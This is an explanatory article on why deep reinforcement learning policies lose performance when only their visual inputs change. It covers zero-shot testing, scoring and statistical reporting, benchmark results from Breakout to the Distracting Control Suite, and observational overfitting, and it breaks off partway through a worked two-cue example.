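# Why deep reinforcement learning policies fail when their inputs change: zero-shot tests and what they show

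## What is input shift, and what makes a test of it zero-shot?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot arm, receives a numerical reward for good results, and adjusts itself to collect more. In deep reinforcement learning, the program is a neural network, often one that works directly from pixels. These networks play Atari games and steer robot arms, but many fail when the picture changes in ways irrelevant to the task. A change to the network's input that leaves its task the same is called an input shift.

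In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, Gamrian and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to play Breakout, an Atari game in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. After 43 million frames, it scored 302 points. They then drew extra shapes on the screen without changing the rules. The same network scored 3 with a fixed rectangle, 0 with a square that occasionally changed position, 2 with green lines in the background, and 0 with diagonal stripes.

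Moving the camera can do similar damage. *VIGOR* (2026) reports tests on simulated control tasks, including swinging up a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. None of the methods tested had trained on rotated views. When the camera rotated, every method's performance dropped sharply, and none kept reliable control.

Both experiments are zero-shot tests because the researchers froze the trained network, ran it in the changed setting, and used the data from that setting only to score it.

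### Agent, policy and encoder

The agent is the program that acts. At each time step it receives an observation, such as a camera image, and picks an action, such as turning a joint. The environment then moves to a new situation and gives the agent a reward. Training aims to maximize the return, which is the sum of rewards from a given moment onward, usually with later rewards counting for less. If γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on to the end of the episode, which is one complete run of the task.

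The standard mathematical model of this process is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, each a full description of the situation, and a set of actions A. A transition function T, which engineers call the dynamics, gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state, and a reward function R assigns the rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A camera seldom captures the whole state, though. A single frame of Breakout shows where the ball is but not which way it is travelling. The partially observable version therefore adds a set of observations O and a function that maps each state to what the agent receives. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets out both versions.

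A policy is a function that maps each observation to a probability for each action. In deep reinforcement learning this function is a neural network, the policy network, which can be thought of as two parts. The encoder turns the raw image into a short internal description, the representation, and the policy head turns the representation into an action. In one experiment in *DARLA* (Higgins, Pal and colleagues, 2017), each image had 84 by 84 pixels in three colour channels, or 21,168 numbers, and the encoder described it with 32 variables. In ordinary training the encoder and the head learn together, and reward is the only guide to what the representation should keep.

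### Source and target

Higgins and colleagues describe the problem as a pair of Markov decision processes. The policy trains in the source domain (S, A, T, R) and must then perform in the target domain (S′, A, T′, R′). The two domains have identical actions and nearly identical dynamics and rewards (T′ ≈ T and R′ ≈ R), but their states, which here are raw pixels, may differ greatly. In their example, the source is a simulated robot arm and the target is the physical arm. Both arms have the same joints and obey roughly the same physics, and the reward in both domains depends on how close the fingertips come to an object, but almost every pixel is different.

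*Reward as Observation* (Byrd, Blevins and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version, in which states, actions, dynamics and rewards stay exactly the same and only the observations differ. The paper compares this to a racing game after a graphics upgrade, which a practised player can keep playing at once because the rules and controls are the same. It also allows the new observations to have a different format, as when a robot's colour camera is replaced with one that also measures depth. An ordinary policy network cannot accept such an input. Most experiments on input shift make a milder change, altering the image's content but not its size or format.

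Higgins and colleagues describe how each domain produces its images in two steps. A sampling process, G, sets the values of the scene's underlying factors, such as the type of object, the colour of the walls and the angle of the camera. A renderer, Sim, then turns those values into an image. The renderer is a graphics engine in a simulation, and light, surfaces and a lens in reality. An input shift between the source and target domains may therefore come from a difference in G, in Sim, or in both.

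### Oranges in blue rooms

Suppose that in the source domain oranges appear only in blue rooms and apples only in red rooms, and that the agent earns reward by picking up oranges and avoiding apples. The target domain reverses the pairing. This is the example Higgins and colleagues use. Fruits, colours and rewards are the same as before, and only the sampling process G has changed. At least three different rules would serve a policy equally well in the source:

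| Rule | Orange, blue room (source) | Apple, red room (source) | Orange, red room (target) | Apple, blue room (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take oranges, leave apples | right | right | right | right |
| Take whatever is in a blue room | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Take "orange in blue room", leave "apple in red room" | right | right | undefined | undefined |

Higgins and colleagues expect ordinary training to produce something like the last of these. They argue that the most efficient way to describe the source for earning reward would be to have one internal unit for "orange in blue room" and another for "apple in red room". They call such a representation entangled because it ties the fruit to the room.

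The failure starts at the encoder, which represents an orange in a red room differently from an orange in a blue room, even though the fruit and the correct action are the same. The policy head received only two patterns in training, and it now receives one that matches neither, though it may partly resemble both. Training did not determine how the head should respond to this new pattern, so its weights produce an arbitrary action.

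A disentangled representation has separate units for separate factors. In the new scene, one unit encodes the red room and another encodes the orange. The combination is new but each value is familiar, so a policy head that responds only to the object unit will pick up the orange. Higgins and colleagues conclude that such a policy would carry over to the target unchanged. It would, but their example does not guarantee that training will produce it, because wall colour predicts reward in the source exactly as well as fruit does. A head that responds only to the wall unit earns the same return there and gets every choice wrong in the target. Disentangling makes the right rule easy to express, but training also needs something that favours that rule, such as a few source rooms where the usual pairing of wall colour and fruit is broken.

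### Three kinds of input shift

The experiments in *DARLA* cover three cases, and later work has mostly stayed within them.

Some input shifts combine familiar values in new ways, as in the example of oranges and apples. Higgins and colleagues tested this in DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional game environment that the agent views in first person. Rooms were green or pink. Cans and balloons gave a reward of +1, and hats and cakes gave −1. During training, balloons and cakes appeared in rooms of either colour, but cans and hats appeared only in green ones. The test then placed cans and hats in a pink room. Each room held both a rewarded type and a penalised type, so the agent could not use wall colour to tell which to take, and the experiment avoids the difficulty in the fruit example. The test was easier than it may appear because the researchers had already trained the encoder on images that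 showed every type of object in every room, so cans in pink rooms were new to the policy head but not to the encoder.

Some tests go further and use new values. Higgins and colleagues trained a policy to reach for objects with a simulated Jaco, a commercial robot arm, while varying the object's colour and the camera's position. They then tested it with object colours withheld from training and camera positions that barely overlapped with the training ones. They call this extrapolation, and they would call the room test interpolation. Kirk and colleagues reserve "extrapolation" for values beyond the training range and count a withheld value between training values as interpolation. By their definition, a withheld shade of orange is interpolation if the training colours included reds and yellows on either side of it, which makes it an easier test than "new colour" suggests.

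In a change of renderer, the factors keep the same distribution, but a different process turns them into images. The main example is moving from simulation to reality. Higgins and colleagues ran their simulated reaching policy on a physical Jaco arm, with camera angles and colours from the same ranges as before. The real images contained shadows, shiny highlights and several light sources, none of which the simulator modelled. The physics also differed, because the physics engine was imperfect and the researchers slowed the real arm for safety. The definition of source and target includes the word "nearly" because hardly anyone can change the images outside a simulator and keep the physics exactly the same.

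*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) classifies shifts differently, dividing each step of interaction into five components that can change: the initial state, the observation mechanism, the way the policy's actions are carried out, the dynamics and the reward. The observation mechanism determines what the agent receives in a given state, so it is the component closest to a change of renderer. A new pairing of fruit and room changes which states occur but leaves the observation mechanism the same. Both changes give the policy network unfamiliar images, so both count as input shift.

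### What falls outside

Kirk and colleagues use a self-driving car to distinguish the kinds of variation a policy may meet. Weather and time of day change what the car's cameras record, which is input shift. The road surface changes the dynamics and a new destination changes the reward, so neither is input shift.

The distinction matters because a failure means something different under each kind of change. Under a pure input shift, the right action in each underlying situation stays the same, so if the new images still contain the necessary information, a policy that fails has misread them. On an icy road, the old action may be wrong. If the destination changes, a policy cannot be expected to reach the new one without being given it. Real changes often occur together. Rain, for example, alters both the view and the grip of the tyres, so an experimenter who wants to study perception has to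 separate the two effects. Wibowo and colleagues compared methods under different changes and found that no single method was best under all of them, so success against one kind of shift is not evidence of success against another.

Testing a policy on new samples from its training distribution does not test it under input shift. Procgen, a set of games from OpenAI, generates each level from a random seed. In the usual test, a policy trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps and then plays levels from the full range of seeds. Most of these levels are new to the policy, but the same process generated them all. A policy that does badly on them has probably memorised its 200 training levels. In the Distracting Control Suite, by contrast, researchers can train a policy on the plain version of a task and then change the colours, background or camera, so that the test images come from a different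 distribution.

### Two meanings of "domain adaptation"

Much of the literature on input shift uses the term "domain adaptation", and it does so in two incompatible ways.

In most of machine learning, domain adaptation means adjusting a model to a target domain using data from that domain. Park and Lee (2026), in *Domain Adaptation with Adaptive Imagination for Visual Reinforcement Learning*, use the term this way and distinguish it from two related methods that use no target data. Domain randomisation varies the simulator's textures, lighting and camera positions during training, in the hope that the target will fall within that range. Domain generalisation aims to make a model work in unseen settings, for example by altering the training images so that the encoder learns to ignore the alterations. Kirk and colleagues exclude domain adaptation from their survey because they define zero-shot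 generalisation as permitting no training in the test environments and no data from them.

Higgins and colleagues use "domain adaptation" to name the problem rather than a family of remedies. They apply it to any case in which the input distribution changes while the reward structure stays largely intact. "Zero-shot domain adaptation" then means testing a policy in the target domain with no retraining and no target data. That phrase is contradictory under Kirk and colleagues' definitions, but the two groups disagree only about wording. Both have the same test in mind, which Kirk and colleagues call "zero-shot policy transfer", crediting Higgins and colleagues as one source of the name.

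"Zero-shot" also has more than one meaning. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it refers to an agent's ability to take on many tasks, so a benchmark with a single task cannot measure it, even if the images change. In *AnyCamVLA* (2026), "zero-shot adaptation" means adapting to a moved camera without fine-tuning the robot's policy. The method redraws each new image as it would have looked from the original viewpoint and passes the result to the policy, a vision-language-action model, which is a large pre-trained model that takes images and a written instruction as input.

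### Where the zero-shot line runs

Zero-shot tests freeze the policy and withhold target data for practical reasons. Kirk and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning is often too unsafe, or needs too much experience, to run in the real world, so a policy has to perform reasonably well as soon as it is deployed. They add that in high-stakes uses, auditors may have to repeat an expensive check after every update to the policy. Higgins and colleagues note that target data can be costly and that the target may not be known in advance.

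Fine-tuning, which continues training on rewards from the target, is not zero-shot. It also doesn't always restore performance. Gamrian and Goldberg trained their Breakout network for a further 60 million frames on each altered version of the game. At best, this took as long as training a new network from scratch. In the version with the added rectangle, new networks reliably passed 300 points, while most fine-tuned ones struggled to reach 200.

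Unsupervised adaptation uses images from the target domain but no rewards. *Invariance Through Latent Alignment* (Yoneda, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that first stores representations from the source domain. The agent then takes random actions in the target domain, and the encoder trains on the resulting images until a second network can no longer tell its output from the stored representations. The policy head stays frozen throughout. Yoneda and colleagues tested a policy trained in simulation on a real UR-5 robot arm that had to reach a red disc. Without adaptation, the policy succeeded in 15% of 20 episodes, which is its zero-shot score, and it typically pushed the gripper to the edge of the table wherever the disc was. After adaptation it succeeded in about 90%. Since only the encoder changed, this suggests that the policy head could already guide the arm to the disc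 and that the failure came from the representations it received, though the evidence is from one simple task. Target images also help less with some shifts than with others. Across nine simulated tasks, adapting one of the baseline policies raised the average return from 228 to 602 under changed backgrounds, but only from 345 to 417 under a changed camera pose.

Some methods are borderline, though the researchers who developed them call them zero-shot. Gamrian and Goldberg trained a second network to translate each altered Breakout frame back into an ordinary one, and the frozen policy then scored between 300 and 362. But they trained the translator on images from the altered games and used scores in those games to decide which version of it to keep. Someone who trains ten policies and reports the one that does best in the target has also used target data, even if no weights changed there.

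Sources disagree on whether policy adaptation during deployment (PAD) is zero-shot. PAD keeps training the encoder during the test to infer from successive images which action the agent took. Kirk and colleagues accept it as zero-shot because their definition allows a policy to adapt within a single episode. Park and Lee list it under domain adaptation. A definition that requires a frozen policy excludes PAD but still allows a network with memory if its weights are fixed.

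The policy that Byrd and colleagues propose has fixed weights but still fails the strict test for zero-shot, because it needs the target's reward at every step to choose its actions. It ignores the image and acts on the history of its own actions and rewards, so swapping the colours makes almost no difference. On a pole-balancing task, it scored 759 before the swap and 755 after. Ignoring the image also limits its performance; on that task, it reached only 66% of the performance of a policy with full information about the state.

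Even the strict definition of zero-shot excludes only data from the target, so designers can still use what they know about it. Higgins and colleagues centred their simulated camera on the approximate position of the real one, and Park and Lee observe that in domain randomisation the practitioner decides by hand which factors to vary and how widely. A good zero-shot score may therefore reflect both the policy's robustness and how well its designers guessed the conditions it would face.

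## How much do policies lose when only the appearance changes?

### Measuring the loss

The simplest measure of how much return a policy loses is the generalisation gap, which is its average return in training environments minus its average return in test environments. For example, a policy that earns an average return of 900 in training and 300 in test environments that look different but work the same way has a gap of 600 points.

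The gap between training and test scores is easy to misread on its own. A method can shrink it by lowering the training score without raising the test score. Kirk and colleagues note that a model performing at chance in both training and testing has a gap of zero, and they recommend reporting the gap alongside test performance.

A gap in points is also hard to compare across tasks, because 600 points may be most of the score in one game and a negligible part in another. The share of return retained above a random policy avoids this problem. If a trained policy earns 900 in the source and 300 in the target, and a random policy earns 100, the trained policy's margin over random falls from 800 to 200, so it retains 25%. Dividing 300 by 900 would give 33%, but that counts points that need no skill. A random policy ignores the image, so it earns the same in both domains when only the input changes,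 and the same baseline works for both.

Objects may also be harder to see in the target domain. If a busy background hides the ball, for example, no policy could earn 900. To estimate the highest achievable return, researchers train a new agent in the target domain and use its return as the ceiling. If that agent earns 800 and a random policy earns 100, then 700 points were available above random, and the original policy earned 200 of them, or 29%.

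| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation gap | 900 − 300 | 600 points |
| Share retained above random | (300 − 100) / (900 − 100) | 25% |
| Share of what a target-trained agent earns | (300 − 100) / (800 − 100) | 29% |

The two percentages are close here because the new agent did nearly as well in the target as the old one did in the source. If the new agent had reached only 400, the same policy would have earned 200 of 300 available points, or 67%, and most of its fall from 900 would be due to the target being a harder task. The new agent's score is only an estimate of the ceiling, since a better algorithm or longer training might raise it.

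### Why one trained policy is not enough

Two training runs of the same algorithm produce different policies because the network starts from random weights and tries random actions. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how much this variation affects reported results. They trained five algorithms on 26 Atari games, with 100 runs of each, then repeatedly drew small samples from those runs to see what a researcher with fewer runs would have reported. Most published results on this benchmark came from three or five runs.

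The median score across games, the usual summary, varied so much between small samples of runs that it could reverse the ranking of two algorithms. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a reliable median would take 50 to 100 runs, more than most research groups can run. Even with 100 runs in each set, they found that two sets from the same algorithm could have medians that differed by 20%.

Input shift probably makes the problem worse. Two networks that perform equally well in the source environment may respond differently to images unlike any they trained on, because training did not constrain their responses to such images. A researcher who tests only one network may happen to pick one that handles the new images unusually well.

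Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean as a steadier summary. It is the average of the middle half of the scores, pooled across all runs and tasks after the tasks are put on a common scale. Unlike an ordinary mean, it cannot be dominated by a few extreme scores, and it needs far fewer runs than the median to detect a given improvement.

The interquartile mean can miss failures because it leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the runs. Suppose eight runs score 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 in the target, on a scale where 1 is the desired score. The interquartile mean is 0.8, although a quarter of the runs failed completely. The ordinary mean is 0.625. The paper's optimality gap, which measures the average shortfall below the desired score, is 0.375. A report on robustness therefore needs at least one measure that counts the worst runs.

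Any of these summaries also needs a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the score that unlimited runs would give. Agarwal and colleagues propose computing it with the stratified bootstrap. For each task, a program randomly draws as many runs as the researcher has, with repeats allowed, then recomputes the summary over all tasks. It does this many times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In their checks, this worked well with ten runs per task, but the intervals were too narrow with three.

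They applied these methods to published results on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies and mechanisms that much of the research on input shift uses. The intervals of most algorithms overlapped heavily, and most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had reportedly beaten. Determining whether two algorithms differ requires an interval for the difference between them, because they can differ even when their separate intervals overlap.

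When the score is measured also matters. Some papers report the final score, and others report the best score reached during training. Agarwal and colleagues found that on the Atari benchmark, this choice changed scores by more than the algorithms' scores differed from each other. Comparing the best source score with the final target score would likewise overstate the loss.

### Breakout and Road Fighter

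Early experiments on input shift seldom met these standards, but some of their effects were so large that this hardly matters. Gamrian and Goldberg trained their Breakout network with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). A3C runs many copies of the agent at once, and a second output of the network, the critic, estimates the expected return from each situation. Adding shapes to the screen cut the network's score from 302 to 3 or less.

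Each of those scores comes from a test game, with no measure of spread. Even so, the network kept at most 1% of its return above random, because Breakout scores cannot be negative and a random policy therefore earns at least zero. New networks learned the version with the added rectangle well, so the best achievable score had not changed much, and nearly all of the loss in that version came from the policy rather than from a harder game.

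Gamrian and Goldberg also tested A2C, a synchronous version of the same algorithm, on Road Fighter, a Nintendo driving game. After more than 100 million frames of training, the agent scored over 10,000 points on the first level but 0 on each of the three later levels. New agents trained on those later levels passed 10,000 points after 54 to 159 million frames, so high scores were possible there.

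This test isolates the effect of appearance less well than Breakout does. The rules stay the same and the scenery changes, but the third level also has a very narrow road and the fourth has sudden turns. Gamrian and Goldberg helped separate the two effects by training a translator, as they had for Breakout, to redraw each later level in the style of the first. The original network, still frozen, then scored 5,350 on the second and third levels and 2,050 on the fourth. The roads and the other cars were still those of the later levels, so roughly half of the achievable score on the second and third levels had been lost to appearance alone. The true share may be higher, because the translator made mistakes, such as leaving out cars that the agent needed to avoid.

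### Natural video and policies that ignore it

Drawn shapes only crudely imitate the visual clutter of the real world. Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018) used real video instead in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*. They chose 16 Atari games, most with black backgrounds, and replaced the black pixels with frames from videos of driving cars. They then trained four standard algorithms. PPO, ACKTR and A2C adjust the policy directly, while DQN learns to estimate the return of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate.

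The agents trained and tested with the same 840 videos, so this was not a zero-shot test. It measured how well an agent can do when it trains in the changed setting. The paper reports learning curves averaged over five runs, not tables of scores. With video backgrounds, agents failed completely in some games but did only slightly worse in others. A comparison with random noise showed that the content of the background matters. In Amidar, PPO and ACKTR did almost as well with noise as with plain black, but their scores dropped massively with video. In Beam Rider, no algorithm learned a good policy with either noise or video.

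These results show why we need a ceiling, the return of an agent trained directly on the changed input. If no agent learns to play a game against a video background, a frozen policy that scores nothing there has lost all of its source return, but we learn little from this about how well it transfers.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the floor with video behind four simulated bodies from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and this time the scores hardly changed. They suspected that the policies were ignoring the image rather than coping with the change, so they replaced the whole observation with random noise. PPO and A2C learned policies from noise that were as good as those they learned from real images. The agents were making a fixed pattern of movements that earned reward regardless of the image.

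A policy of that kind retains 100% of its return under any input shift, so researchers should check that a policy uses its observations before counting a small loss as robustness. The return of an agent trained without useful images is also a better floor than that of a random policy. If such an agent earned 250 in the worked example above, the policy that fell from 900 to 300 would have kept only 50 of the 650 points that depend on sight, or 8%.

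### The Distracting Control Suite

*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) makes the size of the change adjustable. It uses six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, such as catching a ball in a cup, with returns that run from 0 to 1,000. The original suite shows every task from a constant viewpoint, under constant light and against one static background. The new suite adds changes of object colour, camera pose and background, each with a severity from 0 to 1, and leaves the physics unchanged.

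They tested two algorithms. SAC (soft actor-critic) trains a policy together with an estimate of the return of each action. QT-Opt has only the estimate, and searches for the action with the highest value. Each algorithm ran without image alteration, with one random crop per training image (a technique called RAD), or with two (DrQ). After 500,000 steps on the plain tasks, and with five runs per task, the average scores were as follows:

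| Algorithm | No cropping | One crop (RAD) | Two crops (DrQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 265 | 836 | 808 |
| QT-Opt | 372 | 820 | 801 |

The better policies were trained with cropping, a mild form of data augmentation, so they had some protection against changes in appearance. But without cropping, neither algorithm learned the tasks well enough for its performance to drop much.

The zero-shot test came next. Stone and colleagues ran the policies, trained only on the plain tasks, under each type of change at increasing severity. They report the severity at which the best methods had lost half their score, which for a policy that began at 820 means a fall to 410:

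| Change | Severity at half score | What that severity allows |
|---|---|---|
| Object colours | 0.6 | Each colour channel moves by up to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Camera pose | 0.2 | The camera moves up to 18 degrees around or above the scene, rolls by up to 18 degrees, and stands at 0.9 to 1.3 times its usual distance |
| Background | Under 0.1 | Video makes up less than a tenth of the background, blended with the original |

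The most striking result is that mixing a faint video into the background halved the return, even though the background was still more than nine-tenths the original. Whether the changes stayed fixed during an episode or varied from frame to frame made no apparent difference, so the background did not have to move to reduce the return.

Stone and colleagues then trained agents with the changes present, which gives an idea of the best performance to expect under them. This training helped a great deal with backgrounds and also helped with camera pose. It made little difference with colour, where policies trained only on the original colours already did about as well as policies trained on varied ones. This kind of training therefore could not recover most of the zero-shot loss under a colour change.

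Training with camera, colour and background changes all at once produced much lower scores. In the easier of two benchmark settings, where the changes stayed fixed within each episode, QT-Opt with one crop averaged 317, compared with 820 on the plain tasks. With only one type of change at a time, it kept 88% of its plain-task score for the camera, 92% for colour and 60% for the background. If these effects were independent, it would have kept about 48% with all three, the product of those figures, but it kept 39%. In the harder setting, where the changes varied during the episode, the same calculation gives 39%, but it kept 13%, an average score of 103.

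At that level the agents barely outperformed a blind baseline, for which Stone and colleagues turned the camera backwards so that it recorded nothing relevant. All of these agents had trained with the changes, so the figures indicate an upper limit on performance rather than zero-shot loss. They still suggest that adding up losses from separate tests will underestimate the loss in a place where the light, viewpoint and background all differ at once.

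### Existing methods in 2026

*VIGOR*, a paper from October 2026, tests its own method and eight existing ones on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and four from the simulator Robosuite. In the Robosuite tasks, a robot arm opens a door, lifts a cube, places a nut on a peg or inserts a peg into a hole. The researchers trained each method in plain scenes, with ten runs, and tested it zero-shot.

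The Control Suite tests cover seven types of change: the colour of the agent's body, the colour of the background, video in the background, the position of the camera, and the position, colour and movement of the light. Each has an easy and a hard level. For example, the easy video fills only the sky, while the hard one covers everything except the agent. Robosuite combines several changes in each test scene and adds an extreme level.

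Five of the eight methods include some protection against visual change. The other three, DrQ-v2, TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, do not specifically target visual robustness. DrQ-v2 learns a policy directly from images and shifts each training image by a few pixels. TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 are model-based, meaning they learn to predict how a situation will develop and use the predictions to choose actions or train a policy. The scores below are averages over all changed conditions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets and the interquartile mean (IQM) beside them.

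| Method | Designed for visual robustness | Control Suite mean | Control Suite IQM | Robosuite mean | Robosuite IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | No | 599 (592–606) | 672 | 40.2 (39.2–41.2) | 1.7 |
| DrQ-v2 | No | 626 (619–634) | 740 | 41.0 (39.3–42.8) | 15.7 |
| DreamerV3 | No | 635 (629–641) | 738 | 64.3 (62.5–66.3) | 30.1 |
| Dr. G | Yes | 624 (617–630) | 705 | 54.0 (52.0–56.3) | 3.6 |
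| HRSSM | Yes | 663 (658–668) | 749 | 45.1 (44.3–45.9) | 6.2 |
| SimGRL | Yes | 710 (706–714) | 808 | 40.3 (38.3–42.6) | 7.2 |
| SVEA | Yes | 726 (721–731) | 816 | 82.8 (78.7–87.0) | 38.7 |
| SRM | Yes | 752 (747–757) | 835 | 91.8 (87.2–96.6) | 50.5 |

An average of around 600 out of 1,000 looks mild next to the collapse in Breakout partly because it covers 14 conditions, many of which do little harm. On a normalised scale, TD-MPC2 scored about 0.32 under the hard changes of both background colour and light colour, and 0.05 under the hard video. In a separate experiment, it scored about 0.80 on the plain tasks after only a tenth of the usual training. If the fully trained policies were at least that good, they lost 60% or more of their score under each colour change and over 90% under the video.

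The hard video hides the ground as well as the sky, which might lower the highest achievable score and explain part of that loss, but it cannot explain most of it. SimGRL, which trains with unrelated pictures laid over its images, scored about 0.79 in the same condition without having trained on those videos. So the images still contained enough information to do the tasks, and TD-MPC2's policies failed to use it.

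Averages can also hide all-or-nothing failures. On a task in which a simulated arm reaches for a target, DrQ-v2 averaged 502 with a standard deviation of 450. Returns range from 0 to 1,000, so the largest possible standard deviation with that average is 500, which would require every episode to score either 0 or 1,000. The policies must therefore have succeeded almost completely in some episodes and failed almost completely in others, with few results in between.

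In the table's Control Suite results, every method's interquartile mean is higher than its mean because the interquartile mean discards the worst failures. In Robosuite, the mean is higher. TD-MPC2 averaged 157 on the peg-in-hole task but only 1.0 on opening the door, 1.8 on lifting and 0.7 on placing the nut, so the peg task accounts for about 98% of its Robosuite total. The interquartile mean of 1.7 better describes its results on the other three tasks. Even the 157 may overstate its skill if an arm moving randomly or without visual input earns some reward on the peg task.

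A low score after a shift can mean that a method never learned the original task, rather than that it lost performance. The paper also counts how many training episodes each method needed to reach 25%, 50% and 75% of TD-MPC2's final return on the plain tasks. In Robosuite, HRSSM never reached 25% within the training budget, so its average of 45.1 under visual change reflects a failure to learn the tasks. TD-MPC2 had a similar average of 40.2, but it learned the plain tasks faster than all the other existing methods, so its low score does reflect a loss from the visual change.

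So the fastest learner ended with the lowest average on both benchmarks. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues had found something similar in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), when they changed sensor noise and physical properties such as a robot's mass. Researchers usually choose the algorithm with the highest training return, but that algorithm was not the one that performed best in the changed conditions.

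In the Control Suite, TD-MPC2 scores clearly below the other methods, but the intervals for DrQ-v2, DreamerV3 and Dr. G overlap, so the table alone is not enough to rank those three. Even the clear differences call for some caution. Each trained network is tested under all 14 conditions, so its 14 scores are related, and an interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow.

### Which changes cost most, and does the loss grow steadily?

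Video backgrounds did the most damage in both sets of Control Suite tests, but changes of viewpoint also hurt performance. No method kept reliable control in the rotation tests in *VIGOR*. These tests used a severity of 0.3 at the easy level and 0.8 at the hard one, on much the same camera scale as Stone and colleagues, which allows rotations of up to 27 and 72 degrees. Stone and colleagues found that the best policies lost half their score at 18 degrees, so even the easy level allowed rotations beyond that point. Small sideways camera movements generally do less damage, although DreamerV3's returns dropped sharply under the larger ones.

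The evidence on colour is mixed. Stone and colleagues found it the least harmful of their three changes, but TD-MPC2 lost much of its return when the background or the light changed colour. The results may differ because a new background or light alters most of the picture, whereas a new body colour alters only a small part. But the amount of change in the image cannot fully explain the losses, because a rectangle covering a small part of the Breakout screen ruined that policy.

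Any such ranking also depends on the scales that the designers chose. Camera severity and colour severity have no common unit, so the finding that policies tolerate a colour severity of 0.6 but a camera severity of only 0.2 does not by itself show that colour changes are easier to handle. Losses can be compared under changes that a deployed system would meet, such as the range of camera positions on a factory floor.

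Policies usually lose more as the changes in appearance become stronger. This was true of every method that Stone and colleagues tested, and *VIGOR* reports that returns tended to fall at each step from plain scenes to easy, hard and extreme ones. One variant in that paper, trained with nothing stronger than small image shifts, had an average return of 774 at the easy level and 607 at the hard level on two Control Suite tasks. On two Robosuite tasks, its average return was 134 at the easy level, 113 at the hard level and 93 at the extreme level.

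The loss seldom grows in proportion to the severity of the change, however. With video backgrounds, half of the score disappeared within the first tenth of the severity scale. Once the score is close to its floor, stronger changes cannot lower it much further. If a benchmark has only an easy and a hard level, and a policy passes the first and fails the second, the drop may have come anywhere between them. Finding it takes tests at small steps in severity, like the ones Stone and colleagues ran.

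## Why does training on reward select features that fail elsewhere?

In the example of oranges and apples, wall colour predicted reward in training just as well as the fruit did, so the reward did not favour the rule that would still work elsewhere. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) models this problem mathematically and tests the model in experiments. Observational overfitting is the paper's term for relying on features that correlate with reward in training but are irrelevant to the task.

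### The scoreboard in Sonic

Song and colleagues' motivating case is Sonic the Hedgehog, a game in which a character runs through levels, mostly from left to right. The agent trained on 47 levels, earning rewards for horizontal progress, until its reward reached 5,000. They computed saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the top left corner, along with clouds and background textures.

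The timer and the background both correlate with progress through the level. The game is deterministic, so an agent that repeats a run will be at the same place whenever the timer shows a given value. The background moves backwards as the character moves forwards.

A saliency map is only indirect evidence that a policy depends on a feature, so the researchers ran two direct tests. In the first, an agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training reward of 5,000. The scoreboard alone was therefore enough to learn the training levels, though this does not prove that an agent that saw the full picture would ignore everything else.

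In the second test, they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. Average reward on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for NatureCNN, a small convolutional network, and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA, a deeper one. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the increases were about two and three standard deviations, respectively.

Hiding the scoreboard helped, but the test rewards were still at most a quarter of the training reward. The two are not strictly comparable because the test episodes began from various points in the levels. Even so, the scoreboard probably explains only a small part of the gap. The clouds and textures were still visible, and the new levels had new terrain.

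A similar failure appears in agents that work with text. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents to answer factual questions with a web search and mathematical ones with Python code. The factual questions in training also carried an irrelevant marker, an empty pair of answer tags. When a mathematical question carried the marker, the agent called the search tool, although the question needed code.

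### Separating what stays from what varies

Song and colleagues describe each level of a game by a parameter θ and write the observation in that level as

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s)).

Here s is the underlying state, such as the positions of all objects. The function f produces the part of the observation that follows the same rule in every level, such as the character, monsters and items. The function g_θ produces the part that varies between levels, such as the background, and h combines the two. In most of their experiments, h places the two parts side by side. The dynamics and rewards do not depend on θ.

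The varying part still depends on the state, unlike the background in tests that put unrelated video behind a game. Within one level, g_θ(s) may contain all the information about the state, in which case a policy that uses only g_θ(s) can act perfectly. The policy fails in the next level because a different function encodes the same states.

A policy that ignores g_θ earns the same reward in every level, so its generalisation gap is zero. If f(s) contains enough information to choose the best action, such a policy can also be optimal, but training may not find it.

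Bertoin and Rachelson (2022) argue in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that, because the levels share their dynamics and rewards, they can be modeled as one decision process that produces many kinds of observation. The failure is the same whether the levels are modeled this way or as separate processes.

### Two cues and one reward

A small example shows how training can select the wrong features. Let the state s be a single number, such as a cart's distance from a mark on the floor. The policy chooses an action a, the next state is s + a, and the reward is −(s + a)². The best action is −s, which brings the cart to the mark in one step.

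The agent sees two numbers, x and y. In the source domain, both equal s. The first will still equal s in the target, so it corresponds to f, while the second corresponds to g_θ. The policy is

a = −(w₁x + w₂y),

where training sets the weights w₁ and w₂. In the source, the next state is (1 − w₁ − w₂)s, so the cost is zero whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this, and the source reward cannot distinguish between them.

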